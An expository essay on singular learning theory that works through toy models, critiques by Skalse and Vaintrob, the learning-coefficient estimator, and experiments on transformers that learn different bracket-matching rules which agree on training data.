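If g(B) = 0, then K = ¼a²((a − 1)⁴ + (1 + b)²). Since b is at least −1/2, the term (1 + b)² is at least 1/4, and the expression in the outer brackets always lies between two positive constants. K is therefore comparable to a², and the coefficient at a = 0 is still 1/2. Adding B doesn't change the coefficient because a = 0 already gives the right output at B for every b.

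If g(B) = 1, the parameters on the segment a = 0 are no longer true, and on the segment a = 1 only b = 0 gives the right output. Let t = a − 1, as before, and let s = a(1 + b) − 1 be the error on B. Near the true parameter, changing coordinates from a and b to t and s changes areas by at most a constant factor, and K is close to ¼(t⁴ + s²). The nearly true parameters have t up to about ε^(1/4) and s up to about ε^(1/2). Their area is proportional to ε^(3/4), so the coefficient rises from 1/4 to 3/4.

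| Function | Parameters | Lowest coefficient when training shows A only | Lowest coefficient when training shows A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 on A, 0 on B | a = 0, any b | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 on A, 1 on B | a = 1, b = 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The order of the two functions has reversed. Neither coefficient fell, consistent with the earlier proof that widening the support never lowers a coefficient. That proof does not determine how much each coefficient rises.

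The two columns of coefficients support different conclusions. When training includes only A, both functions are true, so the difference between their coefficients determines how the posterior odds grow. When training includes B, the labels on B rule out one of the functions. Each coefficient in the last column is therefore calculated as if its own function were true, and measures how hard that function would be to learn. The expected generalization error of a Bayesian learner is about 1/(2n) if the true output on B is 0 and 3/(4n) if it is 1.

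In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq of Goodfire AI proposes a similar change of inputs, replacing the average disagreement over training inputs with the largest disagreement on any possible input. The resulting error bound still holds when the inputs change after training. Bushnaq expects the new coefficient to be at least as large as the usual one. With two equally likely inputs, the larger squared error lies between the average and twice the average, so using the maximum or the average gives the same coefficients, 1/2 and 3/4. For a learner trained only on A, the coefficients are still 1/2 and 1/4, so its posterior comes to favour the function that is more complex on the full set of inputs.

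### Shared parameters

When training includes only A, the excess loss has no term for B, but the posterior still comes to assign more probability to some outputs on B than to others, because the parameter a affects the outputs on both A and B. The shape of f(A) makes the loss flatter around a = 1 than around a = 0, and these two values of a give different outputs on B.

If the two inputs used separate parameters, all functions that agree on A would have equal complexity. Let f(A) = u(u − 1)² and f(B) = v. For any v, the parameter (1, v) computes the function that outputs 0 on A and v on B, and its local coefficient is 1/4. Every function that outputs 0 on A therefore has the same lowest coefficient. Functions that agree on the support also have equal complexity in any model where one group of parameters determines the outputs on the support and a second, independent group determines the outputs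 elsewhere.

Sharing parameters makes a difference in complexity possible, but the training loss does not determine which function gets the lower coefficient. If we keep f(A) = a(a − 1)² and change the other output to f(B) = (1 − a)(1 + b), K is still ½a²(a − 1)⁴ at every parameter, and the same functions fit the training data as before. But a = 1 now gives 0 on B, and a = 0 gives values from 0.5 to 1.5. The function that outputs 0 everywhere now has the lower coefficient, 1/4, and the functions that output 0.5 to 1.5 on B have 1/2. A complete map of the training loss over parameter space would be identical for this model and the original, so predicting the output on B also requires knowing which function each parameter computes.

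### What the prior decides

On the segment a = 1, all the local coefficients are equal and K does not depend on b. Training on A therefore leaves the distribution of b as it was in the prior, however many examples there are. With a uniform prior, outputs on B from the part of the posterior near a = 1 are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and their average is 1. If the prior density of b is instead 1 − 2b, which favours low values, the average is 5/6.

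The prior has less influence on the choice between the two segments, where the coefficients differ. Suppose the prior density is 100 times higher near a = 0 than near a = 1. The odds of a ≈ 1 are then 0.0086 n^(1/4), which exceeds one only after about 180 million examples, so the prior delays the change but doesn't prevent it.

The earlier linear model with x₁ = x₂ in training has the same kind of tie along the line w₁ + w₂ = 1, and the prior determines the average output on the new input (1, −1). If both weights have normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, this average is 0 after long training. If the standard deviation for w₂ is 0.1 instead, the average is 0.98, because the prior then puts much more weight on parameters that copy the first input.

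The posterior can favour some parameters over others with the same coefficient, even if the prior does not. If f(A) were a(a − 1)²(1 + b), all the parameters with a = 1 would still have coefficient 1/4, but K near them would be ½(1 + b)²(a − 1)⁴. The strip of nearly true parameters would be about 1.7 times as wide at b = −1/2 as at b = 1/2, so the posterior would favour the lower value of b by that factor, in addition to any effect of the prior. This factor stays the same as data accumulate, unlike the advantage from a smaller coefficient.

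### Does a low coefficient mean a simple function?

In the original model, the coefficient ranks "0 on A and 1 on B" as simpler than "0 on both", though few people would. Joar Skalse argues more generally in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalize well, because a function with a low coefficient need not be simple. A learner's preference among functions that fit the data depends on its prior and on the map from parameters to functions, and Skalse thinks the theory abstracts away from both.

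Skalse's example is a model with 15 parameters that computes polynomials:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

In Skalse's example, the only data point is x = 1, y = 1. The constant function 1 and the powers x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it. Skalse says that 1 is intuitively the best answer, but that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient because more directions in parameter space leave x⁴ unchanged.

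With x = 1 as the only training input, however, all these functions have the same local coefficient, 1/2. K is half the square of f(1) − 1, and f(1) changes with θ₁ at the same rate everywhere in parameter space, so K behaves like the square of a single coordinate near every true parameter. The extra directions that leave x⁴ unchanged on other inputs don't affect the coefficient.

Training on five or more different inputs does not make the learning coefficients differ either. A nonzero polynomial of degree four cannot vanish at five points, so K is then comparable to the sum of the squared errors in the five polynomial coefficients. Each polynomial coefficient adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient, whether its true value is 0 or 1, so the total is always 5/2. Only the multiplicity differs, being 11 if the truth is x⁴ and 7 if the truth is the constant 1.

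Skalse is nevertheless right that this learner prefers x⁴ to 1 when it has seen only x = 1. The two functions have equal complexity here, and the preference comes from the prior. Suppose that each parameter has a uniform prior from −2 to 2 and that the posterior has settled on polynomials with f(1) = 1. The constant term, θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅, must be near 0 for a polynomial close to x⁴ and near 1 for a polynomial close to 1. A product of five such parameters falls within 0.1 of 0 about 17 times as often as within 0.1 of 1. With the products for x³, x² and x held near 0 in both cases, the posterior therefore gives polynomials close to x⁴ about 17 times the probability of those close to 1.

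The model with inputs A and B is a better example for Skalse's argument, because its coefficients do differ. Suppose the right output on B is 0. A learner trained only on A gives an average output on B of about 0.90 after 10,000 examples and about 0.96 after a million, so more data makes its answer worse. Watanabe's theorem on generalization error still holds, since it concerns fresh examples of A, where the expected error is about 1/(4n). If the right output on B were 1, the same training would move the learner's average output closer to it.

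Daniel Murfet, who co-wrote *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, replied in the discussion below *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. He contrasted the learning coefficient, which is relative to a model, with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. He accepted that some models give x² a lower coefficient than the zero function. Skalse answered that this was exactly the point, and called it a "type error" to describe a function as having a low coefficient without naming the model. The two versions of f(B) above are an example, because both can represent the same functions that fit the training data, but the learning coefficient ranks those functions in opposite orders in the two models.

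*A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* disputes that the theory leaves out the prior and the map from parameters to functions. The coefficient is calculated from both, together with the distribution of the data. In the A and B model, the 1/4 comes from the double root in f(A), which is a feature of the map. The prior can change the coefficient too. If its density fell to zero at a = 1 in proportion to |a − 1|, the local coefficient there would rise from 1/4 to 1/2. But a continuous prior that is positive near the true parameters affects only the constants, and the theorems hold for any analytic map, whether or not it favours functions that people would call simple. Foré's objection describes the coefficient correctly, but it does not supply the link to simplicity that Skalse finds missing.

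Murfet divides the puzzle of generalization into two questions. The first is how a model with more parameters than it seems to need can generalize well at all. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to answering this, and the A and B model illustrates how. A regular model with two parameters would have an expected error of about 1/n on fresh examples of A, four times that of the A and B model. The second question is why neural networks in particular generalize well on natural data. Murfet agrees with Skalse that the theory does not yet answer this, though it reduces the question to why such networks have a low loss, a low learning coefficient and a low singular fluctuation, a related quantity that also affects the error. Both questions concern new examples from the training distribution, so answering them fully would still not determine the output on B.

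Murfet also conceded that expository writing had led some readers to think the theory settled the second question. Skalse had named Liam Carroll's post *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor* as an example. Carroll replied that the post claims only that networks have the capacity to generalize well.

Several commenters defended the link between low coefficients and simple functions for neural networks. One considered the polynomial model pathological because its parameters have the same symmetries everywhere, whereas networks gain extra symmetries when they compute simpler functions. Another gave the example of a learner with four hidden units trained on data generated by a network with three. The spare unit leaves additional directions in which the parameters can move without changing the function. Skalse accepted that low coefficients almost certainly go with simplicity in neural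 networks, but maintained that this is an additional assumption about networks and not a consequence of the theory. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) find such a link in small networks that learn modular addition, where solutions that generalize have lower coefficients than solutions that memorize.

The argument from spare units applies only to units that are spare on the support. In Aoyagi's ReLU example, the unit ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ − 1) adds nothing to the coefficient when the inputs are positive, even though its output grows without limit as the inputs become more negative. A network that contains this unit can have the same coefficient as one where the unit is off for all inputs. Levine likewise cautions that the theory does not guarantee that the solution with the lowest coefficient implements the intended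 behaviour, since that solution may be a shortcut that works only on the training distribution.

Skalse also doubts that the most singular points come to dominate the posterior when the loss is not analytic. The example is the loss min(|x|, |y|), which is zero on two crossing lines. On a square with sides from −1 to 1, consider the area where the loss is below a small tolerance. Only about 10 per cent of that area lies within 0.1 of the crossing in both coordinates, however small the tolerance. The analytic loss x²y² is zero on the same two lines but is flatter where they cross. For this loss, the share is about 55 per cent at a tolerance of one in a hundred million, and it approaches 100 per cent as the tolerance goes to zero. Within each loss, every point on the lines has the same local coefficient. The posterior concentrates at the crossing of the analytic loss only because the multiplicity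 is higher there. The A and B model has an analytic loss but no crossing, so no single point comes to dominate. Its posterior concentrates on the whole segment a = 1, with outputs on B from 0.5 to 1.5.

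## Rare inputs and limited data

In the exact theory, an input on which two candidate functions disagree (a disambiguating input) changes the set of true parameters W0 however rarely it occurs, because the tolerance eventually shrinks below any positive excess loss. But a learner with n examples can distinguish excess losses only down to about 1/n, and its sample will probably not contain an input whose probability is far below 1/n.

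### Occasional exceptions to a tie

Take the linear model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ again, where each input has mean zero and mean square one. This time let the truth be x₂, which is the parameter (0, 1). In a fraction p of the examples x₁ and x₂ vary independently, and in all the others they are equal. With u = w₁ and v = w₂ − 1, the excess loss is

K = ½(1 − p)(u + v)² + ½p(u² + v²).

On the line w₁ + w₂ = 1, the first term is zero. The wrong solution (1, 0), which copies x₁, lies on this line and has an excess loss of p, so each training example adds p on average to its total excess loss.

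The parameters with K ≤ ε fill an ellipse that extends about √ε across the line and √(2ε/p) along it in each direction. If each weight ranges from −2 to 2 and the tolerance ε is well above p, the ellipse is too long for the square of allowed weights. The parameters with K ≤ ε then form a strip from one edge of the square to the other, with area proportional to √ε, so the volume exponent is 1/2. When ε is well below p, the whole ellipse fits inside the square and its area is proportional to ε, so the exponent is 1. At p = 0.001, lowering the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 shrinks the area by a factor of about 3.3, which is close to √10. Lowering it from 0.0001 to 0.00001 shrinks the area by a factor of 10.

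After n examples the relevant tolerance is about 1/n, so the change appears near n = 1/p. If the prior is uniform and the label noise averages out, the posterior density at (1, 0) is e^(−np) times the density at (0, 1). For p = 0.001, this ratio is 0.90 after 100 examples, 0.37 after 1,000 and 0.00005 after 10,000.

Actual samples vary around these figures. A sample of 1,000 examples has a 37 per cent chance of containing none in which the inputs vary independently. Every point on the line then fits the sample equally well, so the posterior along the line is the same as the prior. A single example in which they do vary independently is still only weak evidence against (1, 0). It lowers the log odds of (1, 0) by 1 on average, but the label noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1.4.

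### When the simpler solution wins

A wrong solution can last longer if it also has a lower coefficient. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, compare a simple solution u with a more accurate but more complex solution v. Setting the log odds from the local free energy expansion to zero, and ignoring the smaller terms, shows that the posterior prefers u as long as

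n / log n < (λ(v) − λ(u)) / (L(u) − L(v)).

The numerator is the difference in coefficients and the denominator is the difference in average loss. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, who are concerned with AI alignment, take u to be a simplified version of the behaviour the developers intended. Even if the intended behaviour is the best solution for the training data, a learner with limited data may learn the simplification instead. As evidence that this happens outside Bayesian learning, they cite work by Carroll and others on transformers trained to do linear regression from examples in their input. Gradient descent first approached a solution that generalizes, with a lower estimated coefficient, and later converged to one that memorizes, with a higher estimate.

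The rule can be tested on the model with inputs A and B. Fix b at 0, so that f(A) = a(a − 1)² and f(B) = a. Let B appear in 0.1 per cent of the examples, labelled 0, while A is also labelled 0. Then

K = ½(0.999)a²(a − 1)⁴ + ½(0.001)a².

The solution a = 0 is exactly right and has coefficient 1/2. The solution a = 1 is wrong on B, which adds 0.0005 per example to its loss, but its coefficient was 1/4 when the training inputs included only A. The threshold for n/log n is therefore (1/2 − 1/4)/0.0005 = 500, which is reached at about n = 4,170. A sample of that size contains about four cases of B.

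Integrating e^(−nK) numerically around each solution gives nearly the same answer. The odds are about 3 to 1 in favour of a ≈ 1 after 1,000 examples, roughly even after 4,060, and 13 to 1 against it after 10,000. These figures again assume that the label noise averages out. Each case of B lowers the log odds of a = 1 by 1/2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so four cases lower them by 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. Two training sets of 4,000 examples can therefore easily favour different solutions.

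The number of rare cases matters much more than their frequency. In this model, the preference flips after about ½ log n cases of B. If B appeared once in a million examples, the flip would come after about 7.9 million examples, which contain about eight cases of B. A larger difference in complexity requires many more cases. If the coefficients differed by 100 and B again made up 0.1 per cent of the data, the flip would take about three million examples, including about 3,000 cases of B. The coin-placement experiments on learned goals, described later, also vary how often training includes exceptions.

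The coefficient of 1/4 no longer strictly applies once training includes B. The rare cases move the nearby minimum of K from a = 1 to about a = 0.917, where the second derivative is positive and the exact local coefficient is 1/2. The two solutions are therefore equally complex by their exact coefficients. The rule still works because the loss at 0.917 is only about 0.00006 lower than at a = 1, and 4,000 examples are too few to resolve that difference. The volume near a = 1 still shrinks roughly as ε^(1/4) at the tolerances such a sample can resolve.

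### How the estimator works

Researchers who estimate the coefficient of a network also work at a finite tolerance. The estimator of Lau and colleagues starts from a trained parameter w* and samples parameters w around it with probability density proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

where L_n is the average training loss and β is the inverse temperature. The second term keeps the samples near w*, more tightly for larger γ. The estimate is

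λ̂ = nβ · (mean of L_n(w) over the samples − L_n(w*)).

If small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, the estimate is low. Lau and colleagues draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step follows the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data, pulls the parameter back towards w* and adds random noise. A step takes about as much computation as one step of ordinary training.

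The volume law explains why this average gives the exponent. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, the volume of parameters with excess loss close to ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). Sampling weights this volume by e^(−nβε), which makes the mean of ε equal to λ/(nβ), and multiplying that mean by nβ gives λ. Because the samples have excess losses of around λ/(nβ), the estimator measures how volume grows near that tolerance. If the exponent is different at much smaller tolerances, the estimate does not show it.

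The standard inverse temperature, β = 1/log n, comes from *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012). The free energy equals the mean total training loss, averaged over all inverse temperatures from 0 to 1. *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (Imai, 2019) explains that, by the mean value theorem, the mean total loss at some single inverse temperature equals the free energy. Watanabe proved that this inverse temperature, multiplied by log n, tends to 1 as n grows. At β = 1/log n, the mean total loss is therefore close to nL_n(w₀) + λ log n, where w₀ is a true parameter. Subtracting the total loss at the solution and dividing by log n gives the coefficient λ.

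Imai notes that this approximation omits the log log n term of the free energy, which is present whenever the multiplicity is above 1. The earlier example K = a²b² has coefficient 1/2, but because its multiplicity is 2, its volume shrinks with an exponent of only about 0.41 at a tolerance of 0.0001.

### Estimates depend on input frequencies

For a direction in which the loss is quadratic with second derivative h, the estimator's average has a simple form. The direction contributes

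½ · nβh / (nβh + γ).

This is close to 1/2 when nβh is much larger than γ, and close to 0 when nβh is much smaller than γ. In the linear model, the second derivative is 2 − p across the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 and p along it. The table gives the resulting estimates for γ = 1 and β = 1/log n, using the average loss instead of the training loss.

| Examples | Estimate at (0, 1), p = 0.001 | Estimate at (0, 1), p = 0.1 | Estimate at (1, 0), p = 0.001 |
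|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.76 | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 1.00 | −7.6 |

The exact coefficient at (0, 1) is 1 for both values of p, because changing input frequencies by bounded factors cannot alter it. But the estimate at 10,000 examples rises from 0.76 to 1.00 when the exceptions become more common. Researchers have also measured shifts in the estimates for bracket-matching networks, described below. Such a shift does not necessarily mean that the exact coefficient has changed.

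The last column gives the estimates at (1, 0), which is not a minimum of the loss. With 1,000 examples, the estimate looks like that of an ordinary solution with coefficient 1/2. With more examples it becomes negative, because the sampler reaches nearby parameters with lower loss.

Language has a long tail of rare inputs, which makes the gap much larger. The earlier model has a separate weight for each token. If there are 50,000 tokens with frequencies inversely proportional to their rank, the exact coefficient is 25,000, because every token has positive probability. With γ = 1 and β = 1/log n, the estimate is about 300 for 10,000 examples, 6,900 for 1 million and 23,800 for 100 million.

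Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, prove a related result for models of token sequences. They decompose the probabilities of continuations given contexts into patterns called modes, each with a singular value that measures its size. One simple kind of mode is a pair of tokens that appear only together, and its singular value is the square root of the pair's probability. Removing the small modes gives a simplified data distribution. The theorem bounds the difference between the estimates for the original and simplified distributions by

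nβQA / (γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβB,

up to terms that vanish for large samples and with a constant step size in the sampler. A and B limit how much the change of distribution affects the gradient of the loss and the loss itself. Q limits the size of the gradient, and M limits how fast the gradient changes as the weights change. If A and B are small, the estimator can't tell the two distributions apart.

The inverse temperature β therefore sets the resolution of the estimate. As β rises, the bound loosens unless A and B fall, so fewer modes can be removed without a visible effect, and rarer pairs of tokens begin to affect the estimate. Chen and Murfet think this may also explain why estimates for language models are usable. A trained language model is unlikely to be at a minimum of the true average loss, but it may be near a minimum of the loss for the modes it has learned. The parameter (1, 0) in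 the table is a small-scale illustration, because with 1,000 examples the inputs on which it is wrong hardly affect the estimate.

In practice, estimates can be insensitive to rare inputs. Researchers often use values of β other than 1/log n because the sampler works better with them. For the open language model Pythia-6.9B, Chen and Murfet report nβ = 10, which the standard β would give for a data set of about 36 examples. With nβ = 10, a change to the weights that raises the loss by 1 on one input in a thousand raises the exponent nβL_n by only 0.01.

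The theorem also requires M to be below γ/(nβ), which is 30 here, so the pull towards w* must be stronger than the curvature of the loss. Chen and Murfet found no measurements of this curvature for large transformers, but they cite a value of 150 for the largest second derivative in a small image network. When the condition holds, the formula above implies that every quadratic direction contributes less than 1/4 to the estimate, instead of its exact share of 1/2. These estimates are therefore better suited to comparing networks than to giving exact coefficients.

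### Does the exact limit matter?

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob argues that only the finite-scale quantity is meaningful for realistic networks, because almost any approximation or noise destroys an exact singularity. Vaintrob concludes that in the infinite-data limit such a network would usually behave like a regular model, apart from small corrections due to the architecture. In the A and B model, for example, a single case of B in a thousand was enough to replace the flat minimum at a = 1 with an ordinary one.

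Some exact degeneracies remain. Rescaling the weights of a ReLU unit leaves the function unchanged whatever the data, and weights that act only on inputs outside the support are still exactly free. But those weights are free only because such inputs have probability exactly zero. If a pixel is black in all but one image in a billion, the weights that act only on that pixel are no longer exactly free.

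In another of Vaintrob's examples, the small quantities have no clear cut-off. A linear network that multiplies two matrices to reproduce a target matrix has an exact coefficient that depends on how many of the target's singular values are zero. In trained networks, the singular values of weight matrices fall off roughly as a power of their rank, with an exponent of about −0.3 to −0.5. Any line between "zero" and "not zero" therefore has many values close to it on both sides. Vaintrob reports that treating the smaller ones as zero gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy. Token frequencies in the 50,000-token example have no clear cut-off either, and its estimate keeps rising from ten thousand to a hundred million examples.

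In *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, Vaintrob applies the argument to a network where the singularity is exact. The network has 128 tanh units and 256 weights, its inputs are normally distributed, and the true function is zero. Vaintrob expands the network's output in Hermite polynomials, which suit normally distributed inputs. The higher terms are so small that each is detectable only with a very large sample. The number of detectable terms and the estimate λ̂ should therefore both grow roughly as the square of log n, and a sampling experiment agreed with this. Vaintrob gives the exact coefficient as 64 and argues that λ̂ would reach it only with an astronomically large data set.

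In the comments, a reader objected that the exact coefficient is far below 64. Vaintrob accepted the correction and added that Watanabe had pointed out the same error by email. A volume count like the earlier one for two tanh units confirms the correction. It uses the set of parameters where all 128 inner weights are below ε^(1/46) and the first eleven odd-power terms of the output's Taylor series are below √ε. The later terms are then automatically small. The volume of this set is proportional to ε^(5.65), so the coefficient is at most about 5.7.

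Vaintrob maintained that the main point stands, and the same count supports this. The count is valid only when the inner weights are small. Keeping them below 0.5 requires a tolerance of about 10⁻¹⁴, and keeping them below 0.1 requires about 10⁻⁴⁶. No training set is large enough to resolve tolerances this small.

The reader replied that the argument depends on the coefficient growing with the network's width, which does not happen in a two-layer linear network. There the excess loss is proportional to the square of a single sum of products of weights, and the coefficient is 1/2 at any width. Vaintrob agreed, and said that some unusual activation functions also give low coefficients. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* had already made exceptions for highly symmetric tasks on linear models and for models with about 20 parameters. Lau and colleagues checked their estimator against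 exact values on deep linear networks, which are close to the first exception, so its accuracy there does not show that its estimates for other networks are near the exact coefficient.

Another commenter suggested that Chen and Murfet had already dealt with the problem by removing small modes. Vaintrob answered that their paper simplifies the training signal but still describes the result using the geometry of the loss, which is what the objection is about. The disagreement does not affect the measurements, because Vaintrob accepts that the volume of low-loss parameters governs generalization in Bayesian learning and that λ̂ measures this volume at a chosen scale.

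## Experiments on networks that agree in training and differ elsewhere

Real networks can also agree on every training input and disagree elsewhere. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, built a task where this can happen, using strings of opening and closing brackets. Two rules fit all the training labels. The nested rule accepts a string if every closing bracket matches an earlier opening one and no bracket stays open. The equal-count rule accepts any string with as many closing brackets as opening ones, in any order. Both rules accept (()) and reject (((), but only the equal-count rule accepts ))((.

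### Which rule do networks learn?

The training strings have even lengths from 2 to 40. Both rules accept the half that are correctly nested and reject the half that have unequal counts. Li and colleagues left out every string with equal counts but wrong nesting. These excluded strings are off the support, and all are disambiguating inputs. A network's score is the share of these strings it rejects, so it scores 0 if it follows the equal-count rule and 1 if it follows the nested rule.

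Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers on 200,000 distinct strings, showing each string five times. The networks had one to three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. They trained each of the 18 combinations 15 times, using five random initializations and three orders of the data. Every network reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on new strings of the same kind as the training strings.

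On the excluded strings, 66 of the 270 networks scored exactly 0 and 28 scored at least 0.9. One-layer networks never learned the nested rule, two-layer networks tended towards it, and three-layer networks varied most. Weight decay made one-layer and three-layer networks favor the equal-count rule more, but made two-layer networks favor the nested rule more. Li and colleagues infer that which rule is simplest depends on settings such as depth and weight decay, which is consistent with complexity being relative to a model, as in the theory. In the most extreme cases, changing only the random initialization or only the random order of the data changed the score by more than 0.9.

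Eighteen one-layer networks followed neither rule on the excluded strings and instead accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. This shortcut gives the wrong answer on half of the unequal-count strings, so a network that used it in training would have had low accuracy there. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks learned the shortcut early and later suppressed it only on training inputs. All 18 were among the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay, and none of the 60 with weight decay kept the shortcut. If Li and colleagues are right, the theory explains this pattern, because the excess loss does not penalize a leftover mechanism that has no effect on the support. Whether the mechanism is removed then depends on the prior or, in these networks, the weight decay.

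A second task, turning English statements into questions, gave a similar split. Li and colleagues analysed 79 language models that perform this task, which shared an architecture and differed essentially only in their random seeds. In training, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same question as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules differ on a sentence such as "The cat that can swim will sleep", where the first auxiliary is "can" and the main one is "will". All the models had perfect accuracy on the kind of sentence used in training, but they separated into two groups, one for each rule.

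A network's internal activity on training inputs can show which rule it has learned, although the training loss does not. Some attention heads in the bracket networks separate positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones from all other positions. Among the two-layer and three-layer networks with a head that did this on training strings, 96 per cent scored above 0.5 on the excluded strings. However, about a third of the networks that scored above 0.5 had no such head. These heads also do not always implement the nested rule. When Li and colleagues made all attention uniform, accuracy on training strings fell by only 0.6 percentage points on average. Scores on the excluded strings changed much more, and rose in networks with one common type of these heads.

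### How a training string affects each solution

Wang and Murfet asked whether changing the training data could steer networks towards one rule without using any excluded string. They studied 30 of the 270 networks using the susceptibility, which measures how the posterior near a solution changes when one training string becomes slightly more common.

Let L be the average loss, ℓₓ the loss on x, and φ the amount by which L exceeds its value at the solution. As in the estimator described earlier, parameters are sampled near the solution at inverse temperature β. The susceptibility is

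χₓ = −Cov(φ, ℓₓ − L),

where the covariance runs over the sampled parameters. The formula comes from mixing a small share h of x into the input distribution. The average loss becomes L + h(ℓₓ − L), which multiplies the sampling weight of each parameter by exp(−nβh(ℓₓ − L)). Differentiating the mean of φ at h = 0 gives −nβ·Cov(φ, ℓₓ − L), and dividing by nβ gives χₓ. Since the estimated coefficient is nβ times the mean of φ, Wang and Murfet read a positive susceptibility as a sign that more copies of x would raise the estimate.

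To favour the nested rule, Wang and Murfet wanted to lower the coefficient of the nested solution and raise that of the equal-count solution by the same amount. Many reweightings would do this if the response were exactly linear, and they looked for the smallest one. Suppose the susceptibilities of the two solutions, listed over all training strings, form two vectors of equal length at right angles to each other. The smallest reweighting is then proportional to the susceptibility gap,

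χₓ(equal-count) − χₓ(nested).

Strings with a large positive gap should favour the nested rule, and strings with a large negative gap should favour the equal-count rule.

Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities on 1,024 training strings and averaged them separately over the three networks that scored highest on the excluded strings (about 0.91 each) and the three that scored lowest (between 0 and 0.111). They needed the excluded strings to choose these networks because the training loss could not have shown which rule each network followed.

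The strings at one extreme were "almost nested", meaning a correctly nested string followed by two extra closing brackets. They had high susceptibility at the nested solution. The strings at the other extreme were "almost equal", meaning the numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by two and the running count of opening minus closing brackets is negative at least as often as it is positive. Both rules reject all these strings, so adding them to the training data gives no evidence for one rule over the other.

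### Retraining on altered data

Wang and Murfet made two new training sets by replacing some of the 100,000 rejected strings. For the first, they removed 36,600 of them at random and added two copies each of 18,300 almost nested strings. For the second, they removed 67,100 and added four copies each of 19,000 almost equal strings. They then estimated the coefficients of 15 existing networks on each set, and trained 100 new networks per set from ten initializations and ten orders of the data.

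| Training set | Estimated coefficients, compared with the original set | Mean score of new networks on the excluded strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| Almost nested | Higher for nested solutions, almost unchanged for equal-count solutions | 0.004 |
| Almost equal | Lower for both, with the larger fall for nested solutions | 0.497 |

The almost nested strings had the intended effect on both the estimates and the training, and all 100 new networks learned the equal-count rule. The almost equal strings also moved training in the intended direction. Wang and Murfet had chosen them to raise the coefficient of the equal-count solution, but the estimates fell instead. The estimates fell most for nested solutions, so the comparison still shifted in favour of the nested rule.

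Wang and Murfet suggest that the linear approximation failed because the changes to the data were large. The susceptibility formula may also have contributed, because it accounts for the change in the posterior but keeps φ, the excess loss under the original distribution, fixed. An estimate on the altered set also uses the new excess loss, and the two quantities can move in opposite directions.

Susceptibilities can identify strings that affect two solutions differently, but a new estimate of the learning coefficient has to confirm the direction of the change. An example with a single weight and a quadratic loss shows why. With nβ = 100 and a pull towards the solution of γ = 500, the values Wang and Murfet used for brackets, a loss with second derivative 1 gives an estimate of ½ · 100/600, or 0.083. If adding strings on which this weight has no effect lowers the second derivative of the average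 loss to 0.9, the posterior spreads out, and nβ times the mean of the original excess loss rises to 0.085. But a new estimate, which uses the altered loss, falls to 0.076.

The rise from 0.310 to 0.497 is also less certain than the fall to 0.004. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, the difference between these means could have a standard error of up to about 0.07 even if all 200 runs were independent, and runs that share an initialization or a data order may not be. Wang and Murfet attribute the weaker effect to rarity, arguing that adding a given number of almost nested strings changes more because those strings are much less common in the original data.

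### Did the exact coefficients change?

The almost nested and almost equal strings added to the training data could already occur in the original distribution. Li and colleagues generated the rejected strings by choosing each bracket at random and discarding any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so every string with unequal numbers and an even length of up to 40 had some chance of appearing. Wang and Murfet used the same random procedure and kept the strings that met their criteria. They report that about 0.5 per cent of random strings are almost nested and about 3.7 per cent are almost equal, compared with about 37 and 71 per cent of the rejected strings in the altered sets.

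The set of possible strings is finite, so two distributions with the same support can differ only by bounded factors. Reweighting inputs by bounded factors doesn't change the exact learning coefficient when the model can represent the true function exactly. To the extent that the theory's assumptions hold here, the measured shifts therefore come from the estimator's finite tolerance.

The estimator's settings make such effects likely, because they left it barely sensitive to almost nested strings in the original data. If a change to the weights raises the loss by 1 on every such string, the logarithm of the sampling weight falls by only about 0.25 under the original distribution. It falls by about 18 in the altered set, where these strings make up about 18 per cent of examples.

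A change in the training data that leaves the exact coefficient unchanged can still have a finite effect large enough to matter for learning. The share of almost nested strings in the whole training set rose by a factor of about 74. By the earlier volume comparison, this increase can shrink the nearly true volume by a factor of up to about 74^λ, which lowers the logarithm of a solution's posterior weight by up to 4.3λ. That is about a third of the complexity term λ log n, which is 12.2λ for 200,000 examples.

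The answer is different if we treat the training sample itself as the input distribution. The original sample contained only about 500 almost nested strings, so most of the 18,300 added ones were not already in it. Under that definition, the alteration changed the support and could also change the exact coefficient computed from the sample.

The experiments also don't satisfy realizability exactly. These networks give each label a probability, and the loss reaches zero only if the correct label's probability is exactly 1, which requires infinite weights. Wang and Murfet describe both rules as reaching zero training loss, but they also assume a bounded set of parameters, in which no network can reach it. The two solutions are therefore only approximately true parameters, and the theorem about reweighting applies only approximately.

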